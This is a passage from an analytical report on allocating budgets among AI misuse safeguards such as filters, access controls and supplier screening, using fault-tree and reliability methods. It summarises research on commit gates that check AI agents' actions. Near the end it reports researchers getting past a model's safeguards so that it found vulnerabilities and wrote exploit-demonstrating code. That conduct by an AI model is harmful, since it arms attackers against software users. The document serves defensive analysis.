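The airlock study compared this search with the usual practice of buying an upgrade for the event with the highest risk reduction worth, recalculating, and repeating. The slides describe what goes wrong in each round:

- In the first round, the valve ranks highest, but two separate upgrades are available for it and the score doesn't indicate which to buy.
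- In the second, the tank ranks highest, and its only upgrade is very expensive. Several inexpensive upgrades elsewhere might reduce the risk more.
- In the third, the valve and the doors both come up, and a limited budget may not cover both.
- In the fourth, the valve comes up again. The engineers have to decide whether a second upgrade will work as well alongside the first as it would alone.

Experts settle these questions by judgement, and each decision affects the scores in the next round. Mancuso and colleagues report that their method left considerably lower residual risk, the risk that remains after the purchases, than this practice did at different cost levels. A search over every portfolio can't do worse than any other way of choosing in the same model, but it is useful to know that the gap was considerable in a system with only nine basic events. In the invented example, the round-by-round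 practice leads a developer with 5 units to choose supplier screening alone, the only inefficient portfolio of the eight.

The comparison depends on the model's numbers being correct. If the sensor worked less well than the table lists, both methods would be wrong about the real airlock, and the search would be exploiting that error. An optimiser tends to choose upgrades whose benefits the analyst has overestimated, because they look like the best value for money.

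### When the risk changes over time

The 2019 study extended the method to accidents in which the order and timing of failures matter. It re-examined a June 2006 accident at Universal Form Clamp, a factory in Bellwood, Illinois. Flammable vapour overflowed from a heated mixing tank and ignited, killing one person and injuring two. The network repeats the events after the overflow at six successive moments, so a sprinkler that starts at one moment can prevent ignition at the next.

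Risk now has six values instead of one. One portfolio beats another only if it leaves no more risk at any moment and less risk in at least one, so several efficient portfolios can remain even at a fixed budget. The study measured risk as expected disutility, the average severity of the outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100. The program found all the efficient portfolios among the 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) combinations of 18 possible upgrades in about a minute on an ordinary laptop.

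With a budget of 600,000 euros, three portfolios were efficient. All three included the same five upgrades, each with a core index of 1, and they differed only in the choices for one valve and the alarm. Two cost 590,000 euros and the third cost the full 600,000. One of the 590,000-euro portfolios left the least risk at every moment except the first, when its risk was only 0.13 and 0.45 percent higher than that of the other two. Mancuso and colleagues suggest several ways to choose among such portfolios, including taking the cheapest, giving priority to the moments that matter most, and using core indices. In this case, the slightly higher risk at the start would matter only if people had no time to escape.

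An AI developer faces the same problem, but it develops more slowly. A filter may protect well at launch and less well once jailbreaks spread, while supplier screening stays about as effective. The safest portfolio in the first month may not be the safest after a year, and a single probability for each safeguard doesn't capture that change.

The team warns that the search may take a long time with more than about 40 upgrades, in which case an analyst can split the system into parts and optimise each. The analyst also has to list every upgrade in advance, with its cost and effect. *Risk-based Selection of Mitigation Strategies for Cybersecurity* applies a Bayesian network and the same kind of search to cyber attacks on power grids. If attackers change their route after an upgrade, the analyst has to estimate new attack probabilities for each portfolio, because the old ones describe attackers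 who faced the old defences.

### When buying one upgrade at a time is good enough

With a greedy method, the developer buys the upgrade that looks best now, recalculates, and buys the next. The method is easy to explain and works for lists of any length. Mathematicians have proved that it can't do too badly if two conditions hold. First, buying an upgrade never raises the risk. Second, upgrades have diminishing returns, meaning that already owning some never increases the amount by which another reduces risk.

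Suppose also that all upgrades cost the same and the developer can afford k of them. At any point there is a gap between the risk reduction achieved so far and the best possible. Adding all k upgrades of the best portfolio would close the gap. Because returns diminish, their separate gains now add up to at least the gap, so at least one of them closes 1/k of it. The greedy choice does at least as well. Each purchase therefore leaves at most (1 − 1/k) of the gap, and after k purchases

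Remaining gap ≤ (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × best reduction < 0.37 × best reduction

The greedy portfolio thus achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible reduction. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved this in 1978.

When costs differ, buying by risk reduction per unit of cost has no such guarantee. Suppose a developer has a budget of 100 units. One upgrade costs 1 and lowers the harm's probability by 0.0002, and another costs 100 and lowers it by 0.019. The first has a slightly better ratio, so the developer buys it, can no longer afford the second, and gets only about 1 percent of the possible reduction. The developer can avoid this by comparing the greedy portfolio with the best single upgrade the budget allows and choosing whichever reduces risk more. The greedy purchases, together with the first upgrade that no longer fits, achieve at least 63 percent of the best possible reduction. Either the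 purchases or that one upgrade must therefore achieve at least half of this, or about 32 percent.

Diminishing returns are common in fault trees because safeguards that back each other up are substitutes. If the basic events are independent, every tree of AND and OR gates has diminishing returns under the rare event approximation. The exact probability deviates slightly from this pattern because safeguards on alternative routes to failure are weak complements.

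The condition fails badly when misusers pick the easiest route. In the earlier case with two equally easy routes, a greedy developer finds no first upgrade worth buying and gets none of the available reduction. The condition also fails when one upgrade works only if the developer has bought another.

Even where it holds, the guarantee concerns the reduction in risk and not the risk that remains. If the best portfolio would remove 99 percent of the risk, a greedy one that removed 63 percent would meet the guarantee and leave 37 times as much risk. The guarantee describes the worst case, however, and greedy methods usually do much better. The table shows the harm's probability in the invented example under four ways of choosing:

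| Budget | Listing every portfolio | Adding separate effects | Ratios, never updated | Ratios, updated after each purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01114 | 0.01114 | 0.0119 | 0.0119 |
| 5 | 0.01038 | 0.01038 | 0.01038 | 0.01038 |
| 7 | 0.008925 | 0.01038 | 0.01038 | 0.008925 |
| 8 | 0.008355 | 0.008355 | 0.01038 | 0.008925 |

Updating the ratios helps most at a budget of 7 units, where it leads the developer to buy supplier screening second instead of the filter. Only checking the full list of portfolios gives the right choice at every budget. Twenty upgrades make about a million portfolios. A computer can check them all quickly if the risk formula is as short as this one, so few AI developers would need a shortcut to save time.

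Rankings do better when all upgrades cost the same. In *Optimal Risk Reduction Portfolios in Fault Tree Analysis*, a bachelor's thesis at Aalto University, Losoi (2013) set every cost to 1 and found the best portfolio at each budget. For a reactor's residual heat removal system, which carries away the heat still produced after shutdown, the best order for adding backups to components roughly followed their Fussell-Vesely importance. In a smaller system of seven components, one well-chosen backup cut the failure probability by more than 85 percent, and all the backups after the third combined could remove at most another 1.4 percent of the original risk.

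### Uncertain inputs

The probabilities in a fault tree are often guesses, and a portfolio that is best for one guess may be poor for another. Robust portfolio modelling, the method of Liesiö, Mild and Salo, replaces each uncertain number with a range. It discards a portfolio only if some other affordable portfolio is at least as good for every combination of values in those ranges and better for at least one.

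Take the outside model, which has the highest Birnbaum importance in the invented example and which the developer knows least about. Suppose the probability that it helps a misuser could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.15, instead of exactly 0.05. The surviving portfolios depend on the budget:

| Budget | Portfolios that survive |
|---|---|
| 2 | Access control |
| 3 or 4 | Filter |
| 5 or 6 | Filter and access control; supplier screening alone |
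| 7 | Access control and supplier screening |
| 8 or 9 | Filter and supplier screening |
| 10 | All three |

The uncertainty changes what the developer should buy only at budgets of 5 or 6 units. At those budgets, if the outside model helps with a probability above about 0.076, supplier screening is better than the filter and access control upgrades together, because most misusers who get the outside model's help no longer need the developer's system. The portfolio that looked inefficient in the list of eight is then the best purchase.

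Robust modelling doesn't determine which of the remaining portfolios to buy, and different decision rules give different answers. If 0.05 is the developer's average estimate, the filter and access control leave less risk on average. If the developer wants to limit its worst mistake, supplier screening is the better choice, because buying it would leave the harm's probability 0.0025 higher than necessary at 0.03, while buying the filter and access control would leave it 0.0040 higher than necessary at 0.15.

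Losoi applied the idea to fault trees by drawing probabilities at random from their ranges, finding the best portfolio for each draw and collecting the results. For the heat removal system, this produced 97 portfolios of ten components each. With so many portfolios, the core index was useful again, and it ranked some components near the top and others at the bottom. Random sampling can miss a compromise portfolio that is never the best for any single set of values, even though no other portfolio beats it across the whole range.

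### When to buy a measurement

Collecting data can narrow a range, though new evidence may also show that the old range was too narrow. Measurements cost money that could have bought a safeguard. A measurement is worth its cost only if the result could change what the developer buys:

Value of a measurement = expected risk of the best choice made now − expected risk if the developer chooses after seeing the result

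Suppose the developer thinks there is a one-in-six chance that the outside model's probability of helping is 0.15, and a five-in-six chance that it is 0.03. The average is 0.05, as before. For 1 unit, red-teamers can find out which is true by trying to get the same help from outside models. With a budget of 6 units, the developer can buy this test and spend 5 units on safeguards. If the probability is 0.03, it buys the filter and access control. If it is 0.15, it buys supplier screening. The expected probability of the harm is 0.00971, compared with 0.01038 without the test. Spending the sixth unit on safeguards instead would not reduce the harm, because no portfolio that costs exactly 6 improves on the best one that costs 5.

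With a budget of 7 units, the test is a poor purchase because access control and supplier screening together reduce the expected probability to 0.008925, which is lower than the test can achieve. With 8 units, even a free test would not change the decision, because the filter and supplier screening are the best purchase at both values. Birnbaum importance shows which input has the largest effect on the risk estimate, but a developer also needs to know whether a better estimate would change its decision.

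The test also has to be accurate. If it were correct only 80 percent of the time, acting on its result would lower the expected probability by about 0.00012 instead of 0.00067, because false alarms would lead the developer to buy supplier screening when the other pair was better.

### A portfolio of checks for AI agents

In a September 2026 experiment, Zheng, Li and colleagues (*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*) tested portfolio selection on AI agents that propose changes to computer systems, such as restarting a job or changing who can access data. A commit gate allows or blocks each change. It can reread the data, apply a fixed rule inside the target system, have another model check the proposal, or refer the proposal to a person.

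These checks can share a weakness, since two models that read the same out-of-date copy of the data may both approve the same mistake. The researchers therefore gave the gate an independent copy and a second route to the original data source, though that route shares the source's faults. They built 2,880 scenarios from 48 task templates, with ten variations of each task under six conditions. In five of the conditions something could be wrong, such as stale data or a partly completed update.

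The gate chose among 37 plans, each a short sequence of checks that ends in carrying out the change, blocking it or referring it to a person. A check on the shared source cost 1 unit, a fixed rule 2, a check on the independent copy 3 and a person 10. For each situation the gate could recognise, such as old data with a healthy independent copy, the researchers picked the plan with the lowest score. The score counted unsafe actions, added a penalty for cost and subtracted a small credit for completed tasks. They adjusted the penalty until average spending matched a given budget. This method works because costs and unsafe actions add up across separate situations, while the overlap between checks stays inside each plan, which the researchers scored as a whole.

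They chose the plans on 24 templates and reported results on 16 others:

| Policy | Average cost | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed safely without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out everything | 0 | 44.2% | 55.7% |
| Two models vote, shared source | 2.00 | 27.8% | 40.6% |
| Random choice of check | 2.02 | 20.9% | 41.8% |
| Portfolio, budget of the vote | 1.99 | 12.7% | 51.7% |
| One model, independent copy | 3.00 | 16.5% | 45.6% |
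| Portfolio, budget of the independent copy | 3.37 | 5.7% | 45.3% |

At the same cost as the vote, the portfolio cut unsafe actions from 27.8 to 12.7 percent and completed more tasks. Part of the gain came from the weakness of the vote, since choosing a check at random for about the same money lowered the rate to 20.9 percent. Matching the checks to the situation therefore accounts for a little over half of the improvement. The comparison with random choice is uneven, because the researchers matched the budgets on the training templates and the portfolio cost 12 percent more on the test templates.

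The costs are assumed, and the person is modeled as always right. All the AI models were small, with 4 to 10 billion parameters, and ran on a laptop. When Zheng and colleagues left one kind of fault out of the training data, the portfolio with the larger budget did well on some of the missing kinds and badly on others. With partial updates left out, 34.1 percent of actions were unsafe, compared with 7.8 percent for the simple check on the independent copy. A version tuned to keep unsafe actions below 5 percent had rates of 26 and 16 percent on two unfamiliar kinds of fault. In a separate test on financial questions, the benefit of independent data disappeared because the small models were poor at judging the answers.

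The researchers then ran eight policies on a real database, in 216 episodes each. In some episodes, another program changed the data after the gate finished checking and before the agent acted. No earlier check can catch such a change. A policy in which the database enforced every safety condition at the moment of the change allowed no unsafe actions and completed 81.0 percent of tasks safely. The portfolio, combined with a rule that covered only some of the conditions, had an unsafe-action rate of 4.2 percent and completed 68.5 percent of tasks safely. Zheng and colleagues recommend the complete rule wherever the target system can apply it, and a portfolio of checks where it can't.

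## Reliability allocation: dividing a risk target among safeguards

A developer or a regulator can also start by setting the highest risk it will tolerate, then look for the cheapest way to meet that limit. *A multi-objective reliability-redundancy allocation problem with active redundancy* (2020) distinguishes this problem from the reverse one, in which engineers seek the most reliable system within limits on cost, weight and volume.

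In the invented example, the list of eight portfolios gives both answers. The cheapest way to keep the harm's probability at or below 0.012 is the access control upgrade, at 2 units. For a limit of 0.010, it is access control and supplier screening, at 7 units, and for 0.008 it is all three safeguards, at 10. No portfolio reaches 0.007. A later section discusses where a tolerable figure comes from.

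The list works because one analyst can see every upgrade and its price. But often different teams or companies build the parts, and each needs a target before anyone knows the final design. Reliability allocation divides the system's overall target into targets for its parts. An AI developer might set targets for the team that trains the filter, the staff who check identities, and the supplier. According to *MIL-HDBK-338B*, a 1998 US military reliability handbook, infinitely many divisions can satisfy the same overall target, so engineers need a rule for choosing one.

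### The classical rules

Most of the rules assume that the parts are in series, meaning the system fails if any one of them fails (an OR gate in a fault tree). Separate routes to a harm fit this assumption because a misuser needs only one of them. The filter and the access control don't fit it because they back each other up. These rules can therefore divide a risk target among routes, but not among the safeguards along one route.

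Equal apportionment gives every part the same target. If three parts in series must together reach a reliability of 0.729, each gets a target of 0.90, the cube root of 0.729. Its weakness is that it ignores how hard each part is to improve.

The ARINC method divides the allowed failure rate in proportion to past failure rates. In the handbook's example, three parts fail 0.003, 0.001 and 0.004 times an hour, and the system may fail about 0.005 times an hour. The parts get 37.5, 12.5 and 50 percent of that allowance, so each has to cut its failure rate by the same proportion, 37.5 percent. The method would therefore give a developer a looser target for a route it has neglected.

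AGREE, developed by the US Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment, considers complexity and importance. With R* as the required reliability, the usual formula is

Allowed failure rate = (subassemblies in the part / subassemblies in the system) × (−ln R*) / (importance factor × operating time)

ReliaSoft's *AGREE Allocation Model* bases a part's importance factor on the estimated probability that the part's failure causes the product to fail. This is close to Birnbaum importance, so an importance score directly sets a target. A part whose failure brings down the product only half the time is allowed to fail twice as often as an otherwise identical part whose failure always does. PTC's *AGREE Allocation Method Calculations* notes that the allowed failure rates may not add up to the system's rate when importance factors or operating times differ. AGREE also counts subassemblies,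 which suits electronics because every added component can break, but a larger AI filter is not more likely to fail just because it is larger.

When there is little data, engineers can allocate reliability by judgement. In the feasibility-of-objectives technique, they rate each part from 1 to 10 on intricacy, immaturity of the technology, operating time and harshness of the environment, then multiply the ratings. In the handbook's example of a system with six parts, the guidance unit scores 2,500 out of a total of 7,720, so it gets 32 percent of the system's allowed failure rate.

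The minimisation-of-effort method finds the least total effort needed to reach a reliability target, assuming that the same effort produces the same improvement in every part. Suppose three parts have reliabilities of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 and the system needs 0.70. The method raises the two weakest to 0.882 and leaves the third alone. *The Cost of Lunar Landing Pads* (2022) describes a study that used this method to bring each way of building a lunar pad to 99 percent reliability.

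Engineers who know more can give each part its own curve relating cost to reliability and minimise the total cost. In redundancy allocation, they also choose how many backups each part has. *MIL-HDBK-338B* reserves redundancy for cases where engineers can't find better components, simplify the design or run components below their rated limits.

### Safety integrity levels

Allocation is routine in the chemical industry and others that use automatic safety equipment. A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 for a safety function, such as shutting a valve when pressure rises too far. For functions that are seldom needed, the international standard IEC 61508 assigns each grade a range of probabilities of failure on demand. SIL 1 covers 0.01 to 0.1, and each higher grade is ten times stricter.

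*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) describes how analysts choose the grade. They multiply the frequency of the event that starts an accident by the failure probabilities of the existing layers of protection, then compare the result with the tolerable frequency. The new safety function has to bring the frequency down to the tolerable level.

In the invented example, with a strict limit of 0.005 per attempt, the method would assign all the remaining risk reduction to supplier screening. A misuser finds help with probability 0.0785, so screening's failure probability could be at most 0.064, which is in the SIL 1 range. It is now 0.20, and the upgrade for sale would only lower it to 0.15. The method doesn't consider whether anyone can meet the target or what meeting it would cost.

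Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently of each other and of the starting event. Otherwise, Jahanian recommends fault trees. His own method covers functions that limit the damage after an accident. It allows two functions to share equipment, as two AI safeguards might share a classifier, but still assumes that the pieces of equipment fail independently.

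### Separate paths to harm

To find the cheapest division, a developer needs to know how cost rises as risk falls. A simple assumption is that each e-fold cut, which divides a failure probability by e (about 2.72), always costs the same amount k:

Cost = k × ln(starting probability / final probability)

Redundant hardware can behave this way. If pumps fail independently, each on one demand in ten, every extra pump divides the failure probability by ten for the price of one pump. A second copy of an AI filter would miss the same attempts as the first, so the assumption is only a starting point for AI.

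Suppose there are two separate paths to a harm, with residual risks p₁ and p₂ that must add up to a target T. (The sum is the rare event approximation.) Cutting path 1's risk by a further small amount costs k₁/p₁ per unit of risk, and the same holds for path 2. If these rates differ, the developer can save money by cutting less where cuts are expensive and more where they are cheap. At the lowest cost they are equal:

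k₁ / p₁ = k₂ / p₂

so

p₁ = T × k₁ / (k₁ + k₂)

Each path therefore keeps a share of the risk proportional to its cost per e-fold. Equalising returns works here, unlike for the filter and the access control, because reducing the risk on one path does not change the value of reducing it on the other, and each further reduction of the same size costs more as a path's risk falls.

Suppose that two paths each carry a risk of 0.05, that the target for their combined risk is 0.01, and that cutting risk by a factor of e (one e-fold) costs 1 unit on the first path and 4 on the second. The cheapest way to meet the target leaves residual risks of 0.002 and 0.008. The first path needs ln 25 = 3.22 e-folds, costing 3.22 units, and the second needs ln 6.25 = 1.83, costing 7.33. The total is 10.55, compared with 11.51 if each path is cut to 0.005. The second path keeps four times as much risk as the first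 but still accounts for 69 percent of the cost.

The starting risks affect the total cost but not the residual risks, unless a path already starts below its share. If the second path started at 0.005, the developer would spend nothing on it and cut the first path to 0.005.

Each classical rule can then be read as a guess about costs:

| Rule | How it divides the allowed risk | Cheapest if the cost per e-fold is |
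|---|---|---|
| Equal apportionment | Equally | The same for every part |
| ARINC | In proportion to past failure rates | Proportional to past failure rates |
| AGREE | By number of subassemblies, adjusted for importance and operating time | Proportional to the number of subassemblies |
| Feasibility of objectives | In proportion to judged difficulty | Proportional to judged difficulty |
| Minimisation of effort | Brings the weakest parts up to a common level | The same for every part |

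### Safeguards along one path

Along a single path, the misuser has to beat every safeguard. If the safeguards are independent, the path's risk is a product:

Path risk = a × q₁ × q₂

Here q₁ and q₂ are the safeguards' failure probabilities, and a is the probability that everything else on the path goes as the misuser needs. Reducing either failure probability by a factor of e (one e-fold) reduces the path's risk by the same factor, so the developer should make all the reductions in the safeguard where an e-fold costs least. The path's cost per e-fold is therefore that safeguard's cost per e-fold.

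Suppose the first path above has two safeguards, which cost 1 and 4 units per e-fold of risk reduction. Cutting the path's risk from 0.05 to 0.002 costs 3.22 units if all the money goes to the cheaper safeguard, and 8.05 units if each provides half of the e-folds.

In the running invented example, each e-fold reduction in failure probability costs 1.82 units for access control, 1.86 for the filter and 17.4 for supplier screening. If those rates held for cuts of any size, the cheapest way to reduce the probability of harm to 0.010 would be to cut access control's failure probability from 0.30 to 0.062 and supplier screening's from 0.20 to 0.179. This would cost about 4.8 units, against 7 for the cheapest portfolio of whole upgrades. Some of the money goes to supplier screening, although it costs almost ten times as much per e-fold, because it also protects the path through the outside model.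 None goes to the filter, because it backs up access control and costs 2 percent more per e-fold.

### The case for layers

The result for a single path conflicts less than it seems to with the standard safety engineering advice to put several safeguards in front of every route. The result concerns where to spend the next unit of money, and gives no reason to remove a safeguard that already works. Spreading the money also adds little cost when the safeguards have similar prices per e-fold. In the last example, dividing the e-folds equally between the filter and the access control would add about 0.03 units to the total cost. If one safeguard costs four times as much per e-fold as the other, spreading is expensive and harder to justify.

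Rising costs are a reason to divide a risk reduction among several safeguards if each further e-fold reduction in a safeguard's failure probability costs more than the last. A constant cost per e-fold already accounts for the last few failures being the hardest to prevent, since going from 0.02 to 0.01 costs as much as going from 0.10 to 0.05. Jahanian's account of safety equipment suggests that the cost per e-fold often does rise, because higher grades typically need more sophisticated hardware and stricter engineering, operation and maintenance.

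Suppose the price of the next e-fold from each safeguard rises in proportion to the number already bought from it, and rises four times as fast for one safeguard as for the other. Buying all 3.22 e-folds from the cheaper safeguard then costs 5.18 units, while the lowest-cost mixture costs 4.14. That mixture still takes four-fifths of the e-folds from the cheaper safeguard, so rising costs justify a second layer but not equal spending.

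A safeguard's failure probability may also have a floor that no amount of spending can lower. For example, identity checks can't stop a verified researcher who turns to misuse. If the cheaper safeguard in the example could supply only 2 e-folds, the developer would buy those and get the other 1.22 from the expensive one, for a total cost of 6.88. *MIL-HDBK-338B* has a similar procedure, in which engineers change the design and divide the overall target again if a part can't meet its own target with current technology.

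When safeguards share causes of failure, a second layer can add almost no protection. Shared causes are therefore a weaker argument for adding layers than they first appear, and they favour a second safeguard that works differently from the first over another similar filter.

The remaining argument for dividing the risk reduction among several safeguards is that the estimates are uncertain. Suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance that someone publishes a trick that defeats the filter completely. The filter's expected failure probability is then 0.145 instead of 0.10, and the upgrade lowers it to 0.069 instead of 0.02. That is a reduction of 0.74 e-folds instead of 1.61, so the cost per e-fold rises from 1.86 to 4.04 units. Such a chance matters more the better a safeguard is supposed to be, so it most weakens the case for relying on one excellent safeguard.

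Layering safeguards can also reduce the testing needed, if they fail independently. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, while showing that it fails less than once in ten takes 29. Three independent safeguards of the second kind would give the same one in 1,000 after 87 tests. But these short tests can't show independence, and demonstrating it directly would take thousands of attempts against all three together.

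If safeguards can't be assumed to fail independently, tests of two safeguards add up instead of multiplying. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) counts tests this way in an example with five software components and four minimal cut sets. The best plan for 20,000 tests gives 4,000 to each of three components, none to the fourth and 8,000 to the fifth, which can bring the system down alone. Every cut set then has at least 8,000 tests. Dividing the tests equally among the three components of one working path would leave some cut sets with only 6,667. Two components in the same cut set with 4,000 tests each count the same as one with 8,000, so layering doesn't reduce the testing needed.

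The result for a single path is therefore a reasonable guide to the order of spending. A developer can improve the cheapest safeguard until its next e-fold costs as much as another's, or until it reaches its floor or the limit of what tests can support. The developer can then spend on the next safeguard, preferably one that fails for different reasons. This usually produces several layers with very unequal spending.

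### What hardware supplied

Allocation by cost needs a cost curve and a stable failure rate for every safeguard, and most of the classical rules assume that the failure rate is constant. Hardware engineers could often get both the curve and the rate, because they could count the failures of many identical parts over many hours and get prices for better parts from manufacturers.

These assumptions are already hard to meet for ordinary software. *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a British guide to reliability and maintainability, says that engineers can't apportion reliability to software as they do to hardware, because software doesn't fail as a direct result of the passage of time. It also says there are no standard methods for predicting software failures. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research sponsored by the UK Ministry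 of Defence, concludes more optimistically that existing methods for quantifying software reliability won't suit every piece of software but give valuable support to risk management where they do.

Safeguards against misuse also face people trying to defeat them. A filter's failure probability depends on who is attacking and what they have learned since the last test, so it can jump in a day when someone publishes a jailbreak. Cost curves also shift. A curve fitted to Anthropic's older classifiers would not have predicted that the redesign would cut computing costs with no sign of weaker protection.

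Developers can partly address both problems. They can record the cost of each round of retraining and how often the same red-teamers succeeded before and after it, which gives a rough curve of attack success against cost for one safeguard and one kind of attacker. The *Applied R&M Manual* recommends setting less demanding targets for untried technology than for a mature item of equal complexity, and leaving some margin in each specification to allow for shortfalls.

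Repair time is easier to measure than the time until the next failure. Messer (1970) allocated failure rates and repair times together to minimise cost. In *MIL-HDBK-338B*, a system that fails every 200 hours and takes 2 hours to repair is available 99 percent of the time, the same as one that fails every 400 hours and takes 4 hours to repair. Similarly, a developer that patches jailbreaks twice as fast halves the time its filter spends broken, even if new jailbreaks appear just as often. This works only for jailbreaks the developer finds out about, and attackers may concentrate their attempts before the patch.

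### A risk budget for the components of an AI system

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose dividing an AI risk budget among datasets, hardware and models. Their framework monitors a system's inputs and outputs without access to its internals and keeps updating an estimate of the risk from each component. Each component has a limit, and the limits add up to the total budget:

Risk from data + risk from hardware + risk from model ≤ total budget

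When a component's risk rating passes its threshold, the framework changes how the system runs. It might block an unreliable data source, reduce computing power, switch to a safer model or turn on extra filters.

CENTRY partly addresses the problem with failure rates because it re-estimates risk after every interaction, whereas the classical rules assume a constant rate. But it needs estimates that match the true chance of exceeding each limit, and interventions that work. Banerjee and Raju state that users must establish both for each deployment, and they have not yet tested the framework on large AI systems.

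The framework deals less with costs. It penalises delay, extra computing and worse performance when choosing an intervention, but takes the component limits as given. By the result for separate paths, the limits that minimise total cost are proportional to each component's cost per e-fold, which the framework does not include. It explicitly divides only the allowed probability of exceeding any limit. A simple version splits this probability equally among the three components and all the time steps covered, though Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that an equal split may not be efficient. With an allowed probability of 0.05 over 30 steps, each component could exceed its limit at each step with a probability of at most 1 in 1,800, and the error in the estimates would have to be no larger than that.

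Separate limits can also force unnecessary spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limits for three components are 0.004, 0.003 and 0.003, and their actual risks are 0.005, 0.001 and 0.001. The total risk of 0.007 is well within the budget of 0.010, but the framework would still require an intervention on the first component.

Banerjee and Raju illustrate the framework with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines, using inputs they chose for illustration. When the assistant gives an unusually confident answer without sources, the data component gets a rating of 0.977, above the threshold of 0.3. The framework then picks the strictest of three interventions, which drops the unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. This lowers the predicted rating to 0.02. In this example, the rating is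 the probability that a hidden risk variable is above zero, so it measures the estimated probability that something is wrong, not how much harm to expect. A developer therefore couldn't derive the threshold of 0.3 from a tolerable harm probability of 0.010.

The three components also fit poorly with the safeguards a developer buys. Extra filters count as a change to the model, and supplier screening isn't covered unless someone adds a component for it. A sum of risks can't represent safeguards that back each other up.

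The framework could help produce the missing cost curves. Banerjee and Raju want it to keep records that link a system's behaviour to its configuration and to what changed after each intervention. If developers also recorded what each intervention cost, they could estimate the price of an e-fold for each component and set the limits accordingly.

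## Choosing among filters, access controls and external bottlenecks

Allocation rules assume that someone can buy every safeguard and knows how often each one fails. This is roughly true of filters, less true of access controls, and least true of external bottlenecks, which are steps a misuser must pass outside the AI system, such as buying a controlled material. Supplier screening in the invented example is a check at such a step.

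| | Filter | Access control | External bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths to harm it covers | Those through the developer's system | Those through the developer's system | Every path that includes the step, with or without AI |
| Who can buy it | The developer | The developer, or a government that limits who may have the model | Suppliers and governments, and a developer only indirectly |
| Who loses by it | Legitimate users in the fields it blocks | People who are ineligible or can't prove their purpose | Suppliers and their honest customers |
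| Time to install | Weeks to months | Days to months | Probably months for better software, years for common rules |
| How well tests measure its effect | Well for known attacks, poorly for new ones | Hardly at all | Partly |

Anthropic's experience gives a sense of how long these safeguards take to adjust or set up. Retraining Claude Fable 5's biology filter took until August, about two months after the launch, and the access programme for biologists took nearly three months to enrol its first participants. On 1 September the company loosened the cybersecurity filter too. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool can expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session, partly because the filter now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits (code that takes advantage of them).

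A government can impose an access control much faster than it can establish an external bottleneck. Within 17 days of Fable 5's release, the United States had restricted it and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, and had then let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The US has had a policy framework for screening synthetic DNA orders since 2024, but specialists were still writing the standards in 2026.

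### The chance of help from an outside model

The first row of the table matters most. A filter or an access control does nothing about a misuser who gets the same help somewhere else, so the choice among the three kinds depends heavily on how likely that is. In the invented example the chance is 0.05. Call it O and leave everything else alone. The risk reduction per unit of total cost is then

Filter = 0.0016 × (1 − O)

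Access control = 0.0020 × (1 − O)

Supplier screening = 0.0003 + 0.0097 × O

| Chance of help from an outside model | Harm's probability | Filter | Access control | Supplier screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0157 | 0.00152 | 0.00190 | 0.00079 |
| 0.145 | 0.0342 | 0.00137 | 0.00171 | 0.00171 |
| 0.30 | 0.0642 | 0.00112 | 0.00140 | 0.00321 |
| 0.50 | 0.1030 | 0.00080 | 0.00100 | 0.00515 |

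Supplier screening overtakes the filter at about 0.115 and access control at about 0.145. The outside model shrinks the ratios for the filter and access control by the same factor, so their order never changes. It therefore affects a developer's choice only when supplier screening is also an option.

At 0.5, spending 5 units on the filter and access control upgrades together lowers the harm's probability from 0.103 to 0.1002, a cut of less than 3 percent. Supplier screening alone lowers it to 0.07725, a cut of 25 percent. If avoiding the harm is worth 1,000, as in the section on ratios, the filter upgrade is no longer worth its cost and access control only breaks even.

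O depends on the lag between a leading company's model and open-weight models, which run without the developer's filters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that O is 0.05 until an open-weight model catches up and 0.5 afterwards. The formulas are linear in O, so if misuse attempts arrive evenly over the year, only the year's average O matters. That average reaches 0.145 if the open-weight model has caught up for 21 percent of the year, so supplier screening has the better ratio if the lag is shorter than about nine and a half months. For a developer with exactly 5 units, the switch to supplier screening comes at an average of 0.076, as shown in the section on portfolios. The average reaches that level if the open-weight model has caught up for three weeks of the year.

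The lag is a poor guide to O, though, because general benchmarks compare models on average ability, while a misuser needs one particular kind of help. If last year's models already gave enough of that help, a one-year lag gives no protection. But if the help needs an ability that only the newest system has, a lag of a few months may help defenders a lot if they can use the time.

The dispute over Fable 5 was about this point. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that the restrictions followed a finding by Amazon researchers, who had got past the model's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that other models could find the same vulnerability, and named its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its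 Kimi models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*, about 100 security researchers argued more broadly in an open letter that the ban took the best models away from defenders without removing any real risk.

Both replies imply that O in the fault tree is high. The evidence is thin for such a broad claim, because it concerns one vulnerability, Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer, and finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. But a developer can estimate O the same way, by giving outside models the tasks that its own filter blocks and recording how often they succeed. This is the test priced at 1 unit in the section on portfolios.

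Both companies also plan on the assumption that O will rise. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company gave a few organisations early access so that they could fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. If that assumption is right, upgrades to filters and access controls lose value over time, and a developer should discount the upgrades' later years when spreading their cost.

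### Programmes that give vetted users more

In 2026 the leading American developers adopted a common form of access control for their most capable models. The public gets a version with strict safeguards, and approved users get one with looser safeguards.

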